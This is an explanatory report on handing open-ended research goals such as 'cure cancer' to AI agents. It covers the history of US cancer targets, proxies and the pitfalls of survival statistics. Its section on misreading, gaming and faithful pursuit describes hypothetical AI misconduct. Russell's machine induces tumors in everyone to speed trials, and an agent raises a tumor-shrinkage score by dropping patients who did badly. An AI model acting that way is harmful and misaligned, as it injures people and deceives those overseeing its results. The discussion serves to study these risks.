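# Delegating Open-Ended Research Goals: Lessons from Cancer Research for AI Agents

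## The goal of curing cancer and the problem of handing it over

An open-ended research goal names a desired outcome but doesn't specify how to reach it or how to test for success. "Cure cancer" is probably the best-known example. The US government has paid scientists to pursue it on a large scale since at least 1971, when President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act and, as Stanford Medicine's *Reimagining survival* recounts, declared a war on cancer and increased research funding. AI companies now propose to hand a good part of this goal to AI research agents, which are AI systems that take a research goal and plan, run and report the work largely by themselves. Whoever hands over the goal has to define "cure cancer" or leave the definition to whoever does the work.

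Cancer cells keep dividing when they should stop. *The ABC's of Cancer*, an article in a Caltech magazine, explains that most cancers start from one abnormal cell. As that cell's descendants multiply, they pick up different mutations, so a drug may kill most of a tumor but spare the few cells that resist it. Some cells also travel to other organs and grow there, which is called metastasis. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, which differ in the cell types and body parts they affect. A single discovery is therefore unlikely to cure them all.

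"Cure" is no more definite. For a patient, it can mean that doctors no longer find any disease, although cells too few to detect may grow back. It can also mean that the patient will live as long as a similar person who never had cancer. An article in the magazine The Argument suggests a test of this kind, in which the five-year survival of cancer patients matches that of everyone else. For a population, a cure might mean that nobody dies of cancer, which prevention could in principle achieve without healing a single patient. A drug that turned a lethal cancer into a chronic illness, so that people lived into old age and died of something else, would meet the life-expectancy definition even though doctors could still detect the disease.

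### The promise from AI companies

Heads of AI companies routinely cite curing cancer as a reason to build more powerful systems. On September 23, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a post titled "Abundant Intelligence", in which he wrote, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to ..." (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Sam Altman*, 2025). The same computing power might instead provide a tutor for every student on Earth, and because no one would want to choose between the two, Altman proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. The Independent reported that AI "could be close to curing cancer", a much stronger claim than Altman's "maybe". Transformer estimates that AI data centers worldwide already draw about 30 gigawatts.

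Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes, will one day cure cancer. The Argument reports the remark without a date and takes him to mean AI tools that speed up research. Emilia Javorsky, who trained as a doctor and works on AI policy, complained in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* that she keeps hearing the promise and that it goes "entirely unexamined". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came close to agreeing in 2026. In posts that Transformer quotes, he called the line "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and added that most people find it deceptive. He wrote that the remedy was to actually cure cancer, and he accepted as fair the criticism that AI companies, including his own, had yet to deliver on their big promises.

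None of these statements includes a date or a test of whether it has come true. Slogans normally omit both, but an agent cannot work from a goal without them.

### Principals, agents and proxies

Economists call the party that wants an outcome the principal and the party that does the work the agent. Computer science uses "agent" more broadly. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. An AI research agent fits both definitions because it acts in the world on someone's behalf.

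No instruction covers every case, so the agent fills the gaps with its own interpretation. Interpretations can differ widely even when the instruction looks exact. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) cites an experiment in which fifty-two programmers independently wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. On the same real-world driving data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of traffic citations they issued. "Cure cancer" leaves more open to interpretation than a speed limit, which at least specifies a number.

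To operationalize a goal is to turn it into something that people can measure and act on. A health ministry that wants "less cancer" might operationalize it as fewer new diagnoses per 100,000 people each year. A proxy is a measure that takes the place of the outcome one cares about, as when a social media company treats clicks on an article as a sign that readers value it. The endpoint of a clinical trial is the outcome used to judge a treatment, and a surrogate endpoint is an early proxy for longer or better life. For example, a trial might count the patients whose tumors shrink, because their survival would take years to observe. Transformer notes that researchers simply have to wait to learn whether a drug keeps patients in remission for five years.

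Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people or machines are rewarded for improving it. A hospital that earns a bonus for its cancer patients' survival rate can raise the rate by turning away the sickest patients. Clicks may be another example. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argues that algorithms that maximize clicks do best by shifting users' preferences until the users become easier to predict, and he connects this with political extremism. He was more careful in *The promises and perils of AI*, an interview with Pomeroy for the World Economic Forum, where he said that the companies hold the decisive data and that what outsiders can analyze is suggestive but not conclusive.

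### The chain from purpose to early measure

A chain of several decisions links the wish that people stop dying of cancer to the scan a doctor reads a few weeks into a drug trial.

| Link | Decision | Who made it in cancer research |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is worth wanting: longer lives, less suffering, fewer deaths | Patients, voters and politicians |
| Dated target | How much of it, and by what year | Presidents and the National Cancer Institute, the US government's main cancer research agency |
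| Measure of success | Which number will show whether the country has reached the target | Epidemiologists and statisticians |
| Definition of the disease | Which growths count as cancer, and which of them belong together | Pathologists, and later geneticists |
| Early measure | Which change, visible within weeks or months, will steer the work in the meantime | Doctors who run trials, and drug regulators |

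Whether a cancer program looks successful can depend on which number it tracks. In the United States, the cancer death rate has fallen steadily while the number of people who die of cancer each year has kept rising. Stanford Medicine's *Lifting the burden of cancer* attributes the rise partly to an aging population. By these figures, a program would have made progress if its target was a lower death rate but moved further from its goal if its target was fewer deaths. Every count also depends on the definition of cancer, which determines which patients and deaths are included.

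Each step down the chain also depends on a transfer hypothesis, the assumption that improving a proxy will advance the goal it stands for. For example, shrinking tumors with a drug is worth pursuing in a trial if the shrinkage helps patients live longer or better. Someone has to check whether it does, and that usually takes much longer than measuring the tumors.

In cancer research, different professions made these choices over several decades and had time to dispute one another's decisions. A principal who gives an AI agent only the purpose leaves it to settle the other four links by itself, possibly in an afternoon, and may never learn that it made those choices. If the principal instead hands over only the early measure, the agent has a clear task but no way to notice when improving the measure no longer serves the purpose.

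### Russell's machine

The most quoted account of a machine told to cure cancer is a thought experiment in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Russell chose a noble goal because he expected readers to blame the harm in his previous example, social media algorithms, on the pursuit of advertising revenue. In the thought experiment, people ask a future superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds (about nine million people a year). Within hours the system has read all of the biomedical literature and proposed millions of promising but untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced several kinds of tumor in every living person, because running trials on everyone at once is the fastest way to find out which compounds work.

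*Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes an earlier, more general version of this reasoning, which Russell gave in 2014. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the objective includes only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, a system optimizing that objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalize this and doing so may help achieve it. In the cancer story, the objective includes whether a cure exists and how soon, but not the number of people with artificially induced tumors. More test subjects make trials faster, so the system raises that number to its maximum, the population of the Earth.

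The obvious way to repair such a goal is to add the missing conditions. Russell illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and drives at 180 miles per hour. Given a speed limit as well, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic. Enough further conditions will eventually produce something like a competent human driver. This is workable for cars because the damage is local and engineers can find the faults in simulators and on test drives. Russell worries about systems with global reach, for which there is no simulator and no second attempt.

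People rarely need such a list of conditions. Russell told Pomeroy that someone sent for coffee in a hotel where a cup costs 13 euros may well come back and ask whether you still want it, because they know they do not fully understand your wishes. Russell wants machines to have the same uncertainty built in, so that their design leads them to ask permission and accept being switched off.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion about objectives that reward an agent for outcomes alone. These objectives are appealing because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The paper sets out conditions under which virtually any such objective, whether written by hand or learned from data, leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. It concludes that keeping an agent with such an objective safe requires limiting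 its capabilities.

The system in Russell's story would have read enough medicine to know about consent and to know that nobody wants a tumor, but it would have no reason to act on that knowledge, because its objective gives no weight to consent. Whether the story applies to real systems depends on whether they pursue a fixed objective in this way. Today's research agents take instructions in ordinary language, can draw on context and can ask questions, so the story is a poor forecast of how one would respond to a plain request. It fits better when someone attaches a score to the request. An agent that works only to raise the share of patients whose tumors shrink has no reason to count side effects, and it could do harm without being superintelligent.

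### Misreading, gaming and faithful pursuit

A principal who gets a bad result will want to know what went wrong, because different problems need different fixes. For example, suppose a principal wants patients with lung cancer to live longer.

An agent may misread the goal. Asked for a "cure", it might search only for drugs that remove every visible tumor, and discard a compound that would have stopped tumors from growing and given patients ten more years. A brief that explained what counted as a cure would have prevented this, and so would the agent asking before it started.

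Or the agent may understand the goal but game the measure. If its score is the share of patients whose tumors shrink, it can raise the score without changing any tumor by excluding patients who did badly from the analysis. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018) describes as technically satisfying an objective while contradicting unstated goals. *Law Informs Code* mentions a game-playing agent that killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. To guard against gaming, the principal can protect the data and have someone other than the agent do the measuring.

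Faithful pursuit of a bad measure is harder to spot because there is no misconduct to find. An agent might discover a drug that shrinks tumors and report the results accurately, yet patients live no longer than they would have without it. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* gives a financial example, in which an AI adviser's objective is to maximize a client's expected wealth at retirement, but the client wants a comfortable retirement. To use invented figures, suppose a cautious plan yields $1 million for certain, while a gamble has a one-in-ten chance of yielding $20 million and otherwise yields nothing. The adviser takes the gamble because its expected value is $2 million, which leaves the client with a 90% chance of retiring with nothing. Closer supervision would not have prevented this, because the adviser was pursuing its objective correctly. The designers in the example then change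 the objective to the probability of reaching a comfortable minimum. If that minimum is $800,000, the cautious plan scores 1 and the gamble 0.1.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a notation for this kind of defect. Write $G_H(\pi)$ for the value of a plan $\pi$ by the human's objective and $G_S(\pi)$ for its value by the criterion the human specified. The criterion is faulty if there are two plans for which $G_S(\pi_1) > G_S(\pi_2)$ but $G_H(\pi_1) < G_H(\pi_2)$, as with the gamble and the cautious plan. Finding such a pair does not show that the system will choose the worse plan. The paper also warns against blaming the objective for every bad result, because a system may have failed to learn the behavior its designers intended or may have carried out the task badly.

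In Russell's telling, the machine faithfully pursued an objective that left out most of what people care about. It was seeking a real cure, so it was not gaming the objective. If its task had been to work out what the people asking wanted, the same conduct would count as a grotesque misreading. The diagnosis therefore depends on whether the principal gave the machine a request, which it would have to interpret, or a score with no room for interpretation.

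## Turning a slogan into a dated target

Between 1971 and 2022, Congress, the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the American Cancer Society and the White House set five national goals for cancer. The goals were specified very differently. One is a law with no outcome to check, and another was to end death from cancer in the United States within twelve years.

| Goal | Wording | Baseline | Deadline | Owner | Result |
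|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Act, 1971 | "advance the national effort against cancer" | None | None | NCI | No test in the law; the death rate rose until about 1990 |
| Year-2000 goal, 1984 | Cut the projected death rate by 50% | The rate projected for 2000; in another version, the 1980 rate | 2000 | NCI | Missed, after NCI had stopped mentioning it |
| American Cancer Society goal, 1996 | Cut the death rate by 50% | 1990 rate | 2015 | The whole country, at the society's urging | 26% lower |
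| 2015 goal, 2003 | "eliminate the suffering and death due to cancer" | None | 2015 | NCI | Missed |
| Cancer Moonshot, 2022 | Cut the death rate by at least 50% | "Today's" rate | 2047 | White House | Open; recent progress is too slow |

### A law without a target

*The National Cancer Act of 1971* enlarged the powers of NCI and its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health, "in order to advance the national effort against cancer". The Act's closest thing to a forecast is its finding that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when doctors can prevent and treat cancer better.

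The law is much more exact about money and administration, but NCI could meet those requirements even if cancer deaths rose. Congress authorized up to $1.5 billion for research over three years, plus $90 million for cancer control, and provided for fifteen new cancer centers. It let NCI's director send a budget request straight to the President. It also created a three-member panel that had to meet at least twelve times a year and tell the President about any delays.

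Outside the statute, people talked about a cure. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003), Congress had passed resolutions in 1970 calling for one by 1976, the country's bicentennial. In *Hope and Promise Are Becoming More Real!*, an NCI interview with its deputy director, Alan Rabson, the interviewer stated as fact that the goal in 1971 had been a cure within five years, and Rabson didn't object. Norman Sharpless, a later NCI director, said many of the people involved expected a cure in five to ten years, and he thought the success of antibiotics had encouraged them. A House bill introduced in October 1971 would have strengthened NCI "in order to conquer cancer", but the title of the final law refers only to carrying out the national effort more effectively.

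The country therefore missed its popular goal in 1976, while its legal goal was one it could not miss. By January 1975 NCI's director, Frank Rauscher, was describing the aim as developing and applying the means to reduce cancer incidence, illness and mortality. His version specified what to reduce, but not by how much. Otis Brawley, an epidemiologist who annotated Rauscher's progress report for The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*, points out that much of the progress Rauscher cited was earlier detection and improved five-year survival, which Brawley calls surrogates for fewer deaths. According to Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016), critics were calling it a failure within a decade of the law's passage.

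### The year-2000 plan

NCI gave the goal a number in January 1984, which The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer policy, reported under the headline *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000*. The plan for meeting the target followed in 1985. The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report* printed long excerpts from it, along with the doubts of the National Cancer Advisory Board, the outside body set up by the 1971 law to advise NCI.

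The "50 percent" was easy to misread because NCI's staff meant 50% below the death rate they projected for 2000, which allowed for the rise in lung cancer and other smoking-related cancers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of every 100,000 people die of cancer in 1985 and the projection for 2000 is 240. Half of the projection is 120, which is only 40% below the 1985 rate. Using a projection made sense because lung cancer rates would have kept rising for a while even if every smoker had quit in 1985, and a program deserves credit for preventing part of a rise. But nobody can observe a projected rate, so anyone judging in 2000 whether the country had met the goal would have had to defend a fifteen-year-old forecast.

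In *The Next Fifteen Years*, NCI's director, Vincent DeVita, instead described the goal to cancer doctors as cutting the death rate by half "from the 1980 level". If the rate in the invented example was also 200 in 1980, his target would be 100 instead of 120. NCI was thus describing two targets with the same percentage and deadline.

The planners broke the goal down into sub-targets that people could measure sooner than deaths.

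| Sub-target for 2000 | From | To | Evidence that it would save lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who smoke | 33.8% | 15% or less | Strong: smoking accounted for about 30% of cancer deaths, and quitting at least halved the risk of lung cancer within ten years |
| Smokers at age 20 | 36% | Under 15% | As above |
| Dietary fat per person per day | 160 g | 100 g | Unsettled: trials were still running, and estimates of diet's share of cancer deaths ran from 10% to 70% |
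| Dietary fiber per person per day | Not given | 30 g | As above |
| Women aged 40 to 70 who have a yearly breast examination and mammogram | 45% (examination), 15% (mammogram) | 80% | Strong over age 50: a study of more than 60,000 women found 30% fewer breast cancer deaths with screening |
| Women who have a Pap smear every three years | 79% (ages 20 to 39), 57% (ages 40 to 70) | 95%, 85% | Strong: up to 75% lower risk of dying from invasive cervical cancer |

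NCI did not hold all of these to the same standard. It left out colorectal cancer screening because it did not consider the research definitive, though the American Cancer Society already recommended it. NCI admitted that the estimates for diet weren't definitive either, yet it set targets for fat and fiber. Richard Bloch, a board member, asked whether the evidence against fat was as strong as the evidence against saccharin had been a few years earlier. Peter Greenwald, who ran NCI's prevention division, replied that it was "far better", because it came from many studies of human populations, while the saccharin scare had come from a few animal experiments. The breast screening target had a smaller flaw. It began at age 40, but the study NCI cited had found its benefit in women over 50.

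In his article, DeVita expected a 15% cut in the death rate from halving the share of people who smoke, 3% from screening, 10% to 15% from giving every patient the best existing treatment, and 10% from future treatments, for a total of 38% to 43%. He also wanted prevention and screening to supply half of the 50-point reduction, or 25 points. Smoking and screening account for only 18 of those, which leaves about seven for diet, to which he gave no figure. Screening, which had some of the best evidence, was worth 3 points. Treatment was to supply about half of the reduction, partly from therapies that were not yet available.

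On treatment, the plan assumed that five-year relative survival would improve by 1.5% a year. Compounded over fifteen years, that is a gain of about 25%, which would have raised survival from 49% to about 61%. Survival had improved at about the same average rate between patients diagnosed in 1960 to 1963, at an estimated 38%, and those diagnosed in 1976 to 1981, at just over 49%, but nearly all of that gain came early. Patients diagnosed in 1973 to 1975 already had a survival rate of 48%, so the latest figures showed an improvement of only about a point. NCI deliberately left breakthroughs out of its forecast, but the forecast still depended on a return to the earlier, faster pace.

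The smoking target had a timing problem. The planners expected a change in smoking to affect deaths within about ten years, and DeVita's 15% depended on halving the share of smokers by 1990, but the plan's deadline for reaching 15% was 2000. If most of the decline in smoking had come in the late 1990s, the country could have met the sub-target on time and still missed much of the benefit that the main goal needed by 2000.

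NCI could not order anyone to quit smoking, eat less fat or book a mammogram. David Korn, the board's chairman, said that much of the effort would be "out of our hands". He worried that as 2000 approached, NCI would spend more and more on massive population studies to reach the target and "wind up chasing our tails". Bloch feared that the public would see NCI spending the money while cancer deaths kept rising. Helene Brown, another member, answered that someone has to set objectives. She said that the Pap smear had existed since 1938 but that no one had told the public about it until 1955. Board members asked for a projected death rate for every year up to 2000 so that they could check progress, and they approved the plan unanimously.

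The goal also required more money, around $2 billion a year by 1990 according to The Cancer Letter, which warned that the goal would slip to 2001 if Congress did not raise the budget immediately. In January 1990, the newsletter's *Progress Toward Year 2000 Goal Slow, But NCAB Says It's Too Early* reported that the board would not yet judge the program because it had data only up to 1987. NCI later stopped mentioning the goal, well before the deadline, after critics accused it of promising too much.

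The country missed the target by a wide margin, whichever baseline one uses. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reports that the age-adjusted death rate for men rose from 249.3 per 100,000 in 1970 to 279.8 in 1990, then fell to 221.1 in 2006. The rate for women rose from 163.0 in 1970 to 175.3 in 1991, then fell to 153.7 in 2006. The 2006 rate for men would be half of the projected rate only if NCI had projected about 442 deaths per 100,000 men, far above any rate in the record, and 2006 was already six years past the deadline.

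### Half by 2015, and all by 2015

The American Cancer Society, a charity, tried again in 1996, when its board challenged the country to cut the cancer death rate by 50% between 1990 and 2015. Anyone could look up the baseline, although six of the twenty-five years had passed before the society announced the goal. The baseline was also favorable, because the death rate appeared to have peaked in 1990.

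The American Cancer Society (2016) reported that the cancer mortality rate had fallen 26%, by 32% among men and 22% among women. The figure for 2015 was extrapolated from 2010 to 2014. Lung cancer mortality fell 45% among men but only 8% among women. Colorectal cancer mortality, for which NCI had declined to set a screening target in 1985, fell 47% among men and 44% among women. The society attributed the declines mainly to tobacco control, earlier detection and better treatment. It described the goal as "one-half achieved" and argued that a good target lies in a "sweet spot" between what would happen anyway and what is so unrealistic that it paralyzes people.

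While that goal was still in effect, NCI adopted a far more ambitious one with the same deadline. On February 11, 2003, its director, the surgeon Andrew von Eschenbach, told the advisory board that NCI had accepted a "challenge goal" to eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He explained in an interview published by NCI, titled *2015* (Miller, 2003), that he wanted to prevent some cancers and turn others into chronic conditions that people live with, like diabetes. He insisted that he had not promised to eliminate cancer itself.

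This clearly defined what von Eschenbach meant by success, and it did not require a cure in the ordinary sense. But the goal included no measure of suffering and no intermediate death rate, and he said NCI would define milestones later. Oncology NEWS International's *NCI Outlines Strategies to End Ca Death by 2015* reported that a strategic plan was published in 2006, nine years before the deadline.

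Von Eschenbach argued that the target was feasible because knowledge was growing exponentially. He compared this growth to a penny that doubles every day and is worth more than $5 million by day 30, and he noted that the number of published cancer papers had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. By those figures, the literature had doubled roughly every nine years. The death rate had changed much more slowly, and he offered no evidence that it would start to change as fast. His forecast assumed that more papers and better laboratory tools would soon lead to fewer deaths.

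In a May 2003 interview, published as *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003), The Cancer Letter's editors asked von Eschenbach which drugs would prevent the cancers and told him, "You are assuming a cure." He answered that researchers had already proved that drugs can prevent cancer and that he only had to "get more of them". He also looked forward to judging treatments by outcomes that would not depend on survival, although his goal was about death.

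Robert Cook-Deegan, a science historian, told The Cancer Letter in February that ending suffering from cancer seemed to require eliminating cancer, and that the promise invited "regret in 2016". In 2016, von Eschenbach told MedPage Today that the statement had been the biggest mistake of his life, though he still thought the idea was right and that he had only presented it badly (interview reproduced in *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure*, 2016). *Provisional Data* (Tsai, 2026) gives an estimate of 622,832 cancer deaths in the United States in 2025, ten years after the deadline.

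### The Moonshot's arithmetic

In February 2022, President Joe Biden returned to a percentage goal. The White House's *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It* (2022) promised to cut "today's age-adjusted death rate" by at least 50% over 25 years and to improve the experience of patients and their families. The administration also put a coordinator in the President's office and brought departments from Defense to Agriculture into a "Cancer Cabinet".

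If the rate falls by the same fraction $r$ every year, the goal requires

$$(1-r)^{25} = 0.5, \qquad r = 1 - 0.5^{1/25} \approx 0.027,$$

or about 2.7% a year. (As a check, 0.973 to the 25th power is about 0.50.) The White House justified its ambition by pointing out that the rate had fallen about 25% in the previous twenty years, but that is only 1.4% a year, so the goal called for nearly twice the pace.

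There were grounds for hope at the time. *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal of a 50% Reduction* found that the decline in the cancer death rate had sped up from 1.4% a year between 2000 and 2015 to 2.3% a year between 2016 and 2019, mostly because of a rapid fall in lung cancer deaths. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Opportunities to Reduce Cancer Death Rate*, a decline of 2.3% a year would make the rate 44% lower by 2047, slightly short of the 50% goal.

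The decline then slowed. The ASCO Post's *2024 Annual Report to the Nation on the Status of Cancer* puts it at 1.5% a year from 2018 to 2022, and the National Cancer Institute gives 1.7% for men and 1.3% for women. At 1.5% a year, the rate would fall by only about 31% in 25 years and would not halve until about 2068. To halve in 25 years after five years at 1.5%, it would have to fall by about 3% a year for the remaining twenty. The longer record gives little reason to expect that, since the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics Report 2026* shows a total decline of 34% between 1991 and 2023, an average of about 1.3% a year.

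By January 2025, the White House's *The Biden Cancer Moonshot* (2025) described the goal as averting more than four million deaths by 2047. That count, like NCI's 1985 projection, depends on an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. Biden left office that month, 22 years before the deadline.

### What a number and a date fixed

When a target is a percentage with a published baseline, people can measure how far a program fell short. The American Cancer Society could report 26% against a target of 50% and show which cancers were responsible. The first Moonshot, in 2016, aimed for a decade's worth of progress in five years. When a reporter asked in 2022 whether it had succeeded, an official said it was "fair to say" it had, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on President Biden's Plans* (2022). No one could check that answer because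 no one had defined a year's worth of progress.

The target does not specify whose deaths should fall. In The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden's Moonshot 2.0 goal*, Sharpless observed that some states still had much higher cancer mortality than others. The national rate can fall by half while rates change little in some high-mortality states. It can also fall by half with little progress on rare cancers, which add few deaths to the total. Between 1990 and 2015, death rates for cancers outside the four most common sites fell by only 13% among men and 17% among women.

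Both the 2015 goal and the 2022 goal included suffering, but neither set a numerical target for it. At the 2022 briefing, officials listed seven features of cancer "as we know it" that should end, such as late diagnosis and unequal access to treatment, and set no target for any of them.

A falling rate also does not show that the goal caused the fall. Smoking was already declining before NCI wrote its plan. Of the four dated goals, only NCI's 1985 goal used a baseline meant to separate a program's effect from what would have happened anyway, and it was the hardest to verify.

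### The dispute over directed research

Before 1971, scientists were arguing about whether it made sense to aim research at cancer at all. President Nixon wanted "the same kind of concentrated effort" that had split the atom and put men on the moon. Bunk's *Richard Nixon's War on Cancer Has Lessons for Biden's New Push* quotes Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, comparing this to attempting a moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Engineers can work to a deadline when they understand the principles and only have to build the machine, but cancer researchers did not yet know what made a cell cancerous.

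Rabson's memories of the planning support Spiegelman. After the law passed, NCI brought leading cancer researchers to a retreat in Virginia, about a hundred at a time, and asked what they would do with infinite resources. They discussed what sequencing or cloning genes would let them do, but the technology did not exist. "We had the right ideas," Rabson said, but they had to wait for molecular biology to catch up.

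NCI had already tried a directed program. In 1964 it began what became the Special Virus Cancer Program, which paid contractors to look for viruses that cause human cancer, in the hope of developing vaccines. In 1974 a review committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder criticized the program for awarding contracts within a small circle of scientists and for starting a targeted effort before scientists knew enough to justify one.

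Defenders of the 1971 law reply that it paid for the missing knowledge. Benno Schmidt, the banker who chaired the Senate panel behind it, recalled in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* that his group knew it needed basic research before it could hope for cures. Scientists opposed the plan, he thought, because they believed it would take money from other fields and spend it on applied work too early. The public rhetoric did not support his account, but the text of the law does, since Congress credited existing knowledge of cancer to "broad advances across the full scope of the biomedical sciences".

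Science's *Cancer Research and The $90 Billion Metaphor* (2011) reports that the legislation ended a decline in NCI's budget and that NCI spent about $90 billion over the next four decades. Craig Thompson, then president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, agrees with Spiegelman that cancer was not an engineering problem but considers the law a good investment. He notes that within ten years Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop had found the first cancer-causing genes in our own cells, which no one had expected. Their work grew out of research on a virus that causes tumors in chickens, so supporters of directed research and of free inquiry can both claim it as a success for their approach. Thompson also says the tools this funding produced made immunotherapy possible. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering, doctors can now cure more than half of metastatic melanoma cases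 thanks to such advances.

Nobody can show how much of this would have happened if Congress had given the same money to biology without mentioning a cure, and Congress might not have given it. Mary Lasker, the philanthropist who did most to get the law passed, was lobbying politicians, who were easier to persuade with a promise about cancer than with cell biology. Cook-Deegan thought the promises of 1971 did little harm, but also that they did no good and lost researchers some credibility.

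Spiegelman's objection is strongest against a promised cure and much weaker against a goal like NCI's for 2000, which explicitly assumed no breakthroughs. The link between smoking and cancer and the value of the Pap smear were both well established when NCI set that goal. For that part of the plan, NCI had the knowledge it needed but could not make people act on it.

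## Choosing the measure of success: deaths, new cases or survival

NCI defined its goal for 2000 as a lower death rate, but it mostly described past progress by five-year survival. In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), John Bailar, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Elaine Smith, of the University of Iowa, compared the official American figures from the early 1960s to the early 1980s. They wrote that someone could give any impression from overwhelming success to disaster by choosing among these figures.

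| Measure | Calculation | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Count of death certificates that name cancer as the cause | 278,562 (1962) | 433,795 (1982) | +56% |
| Crude death rate | Deaths per 100,000 people | 151.0 (1962) | 188.8 (1982) | +25% |
| Age-adjusted death rate | Average of the death rates in each age group, weighted by the age mix of the 1980 population | 170.2 (1962) | 185.1 (1982) | +8.7% |
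| Age-adjusted incidence | New diagnoses per 100,000 people, with the same weights | 368.2 (1973) | 399.4 (1981) | +8.5% |
| Five-year survival | Share of patients alive five years after diagnosis | 38.5% (1973) | 40.1% (1978) | +4.2% |
| Relative five-year survival | Five-year survival divided by the survival expected of similar people in the general population | 46.8% (1973) | 49.2% (1978) | +5.1% |

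Most of the 56% increase in deaths came from a larger and older population. In an invented example, cancer kills 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 each year and 1,000 of every 100,000 people over 65. If the older group grows from 10% to 20% of the population, the crude death rate rises from 145 to 240 per 100,000, although the risk in each age group has not changed. The age-adjusted rate stays the same because it gives each age group the same weight in both years.

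The choice of weights can still determine whether the adjusted rate rises or falls. Suppose the rate in the younger group then falls to 40 and the rate in the older group rises to 1,050. With weights of 90% and 10%, the adjusted rate falls from 145 to 141. With weights of 80% and 20%, it rises from 240 to 242. American cancer rates diverged in this way. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997), an update of the 1986 article, reported that mortality between 1970 and 1994 fell by about 25% among people under 55 but rose by 15% to 20% among older people. Bailar and Gornik complained that the federal health department and the American Cancer Society had recently presented rates weighted to the populations of 1940 and 1970. Americans were younger in 1940, so that standard gave more weight to the age groups in which mortality was falling.

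Relative survival corrects for deaths from other causes, such as heart attacks and car accidents. It is the observed survival rate divided by the rate expected for comparable people. Here, observed five-year survival was 38.5% and relative survival was 46.8%, so statisticians expected about 82% of comparable people to be alive after five years. The correction adds about eight percentage points, far more than the 2.4 points that relative survival gained between 1973 and 1978. Bailar and Smith objected to testimony to Congress that the United States was about to reach 50% survival. That figure used relative survival and left out nonwhite patients, which some news stories did not make clear.

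Bailar and Smith chose the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined. Death was the outcome people cared about most, and death rates depended much less than the other measures on how hard doctors looked for cancer. Combining all cancers also kept people from reporting only the cancers with good results. Bailar and Smith concluded that, by this measure, "we are losing the war against cancer", and they wanted to shift research from treatment toward prevention.

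### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

Survival statistics count time from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens survival even if it does not delay death. Suppose everyone in a group will die of cancer at 70. If doctors find the disease at 67, when symptoms appear, none of them is alive five years later, and five-year survival is 0%. If a screening test finds it at 60, all of them are alive at 65, and five-year survival is 100%. They still die at 70, but they know about the cancer for seven more years. Epidemiologists call those seven years lead time. Relative survival has the same problem.

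Overdiagnosis inflates survival in another way. Suppose that doctors diagnose 1,000 people with a cancer and 400 of them are alive after five years, a survival rate of 40%. A new scan then finds 2,000 more people whose tumors would never have harmed them. All 2,000 are alive after five years, so survival becomes

$$\frac{400 + 2{,}000}{1{,}000 + 2{,}000} = 80\%.$$

Survival has doubled, although the same 600 people have died. Incidence has tripled, which looks like an epidemic. The number of deaths is the only one of the three measures that shows no change, but it leaves out the surgery and worry that 2,000 healthy people went through.

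Bailar and Smith had reason to think that this affected both incidence and survival. In 1974 the public learned that the wives of the President and Vice President had breast cancer, and many more women went for mammograms. Recorded breast cancer incidence jumped that year and then dropped back, with no matching change in deaths. Pathologists who examined old men's prostates often found cancer in about a quarter of them, a far larger share than ever became ill with it.

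Bailar and Smith's best evidence came from randomized trials of lung cancer screening. Doctors found more cancers in the screened group than in the comparison group, and found them at earlier stages. A larger share of the screened patients survived, but the number of deaths was nearly the same in both groups. Bailar and Smith attributed this pattern to harmless growths that look like cancer under a microscope, though lead time could also have produced some of the survival gain.

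### Whether survival gains go with fewer deaths

In *Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?*, Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin (2000) compared changes in five-year survival and mortality for 20 types of solid tumor between 1950 and 1995. Survival rose for all 20, but mortality fell for only 12 and rose for the other eight. The correlation between the two changes was zero. If the survival gains had come mostly from better treatment, mortality should have fallen most for the cancers whose survival rose most. Survival had instead tended to rise most where diagnoses had risen most, and Welch and colleagues concluded that changes in diagnosis were the main reason for the gains.

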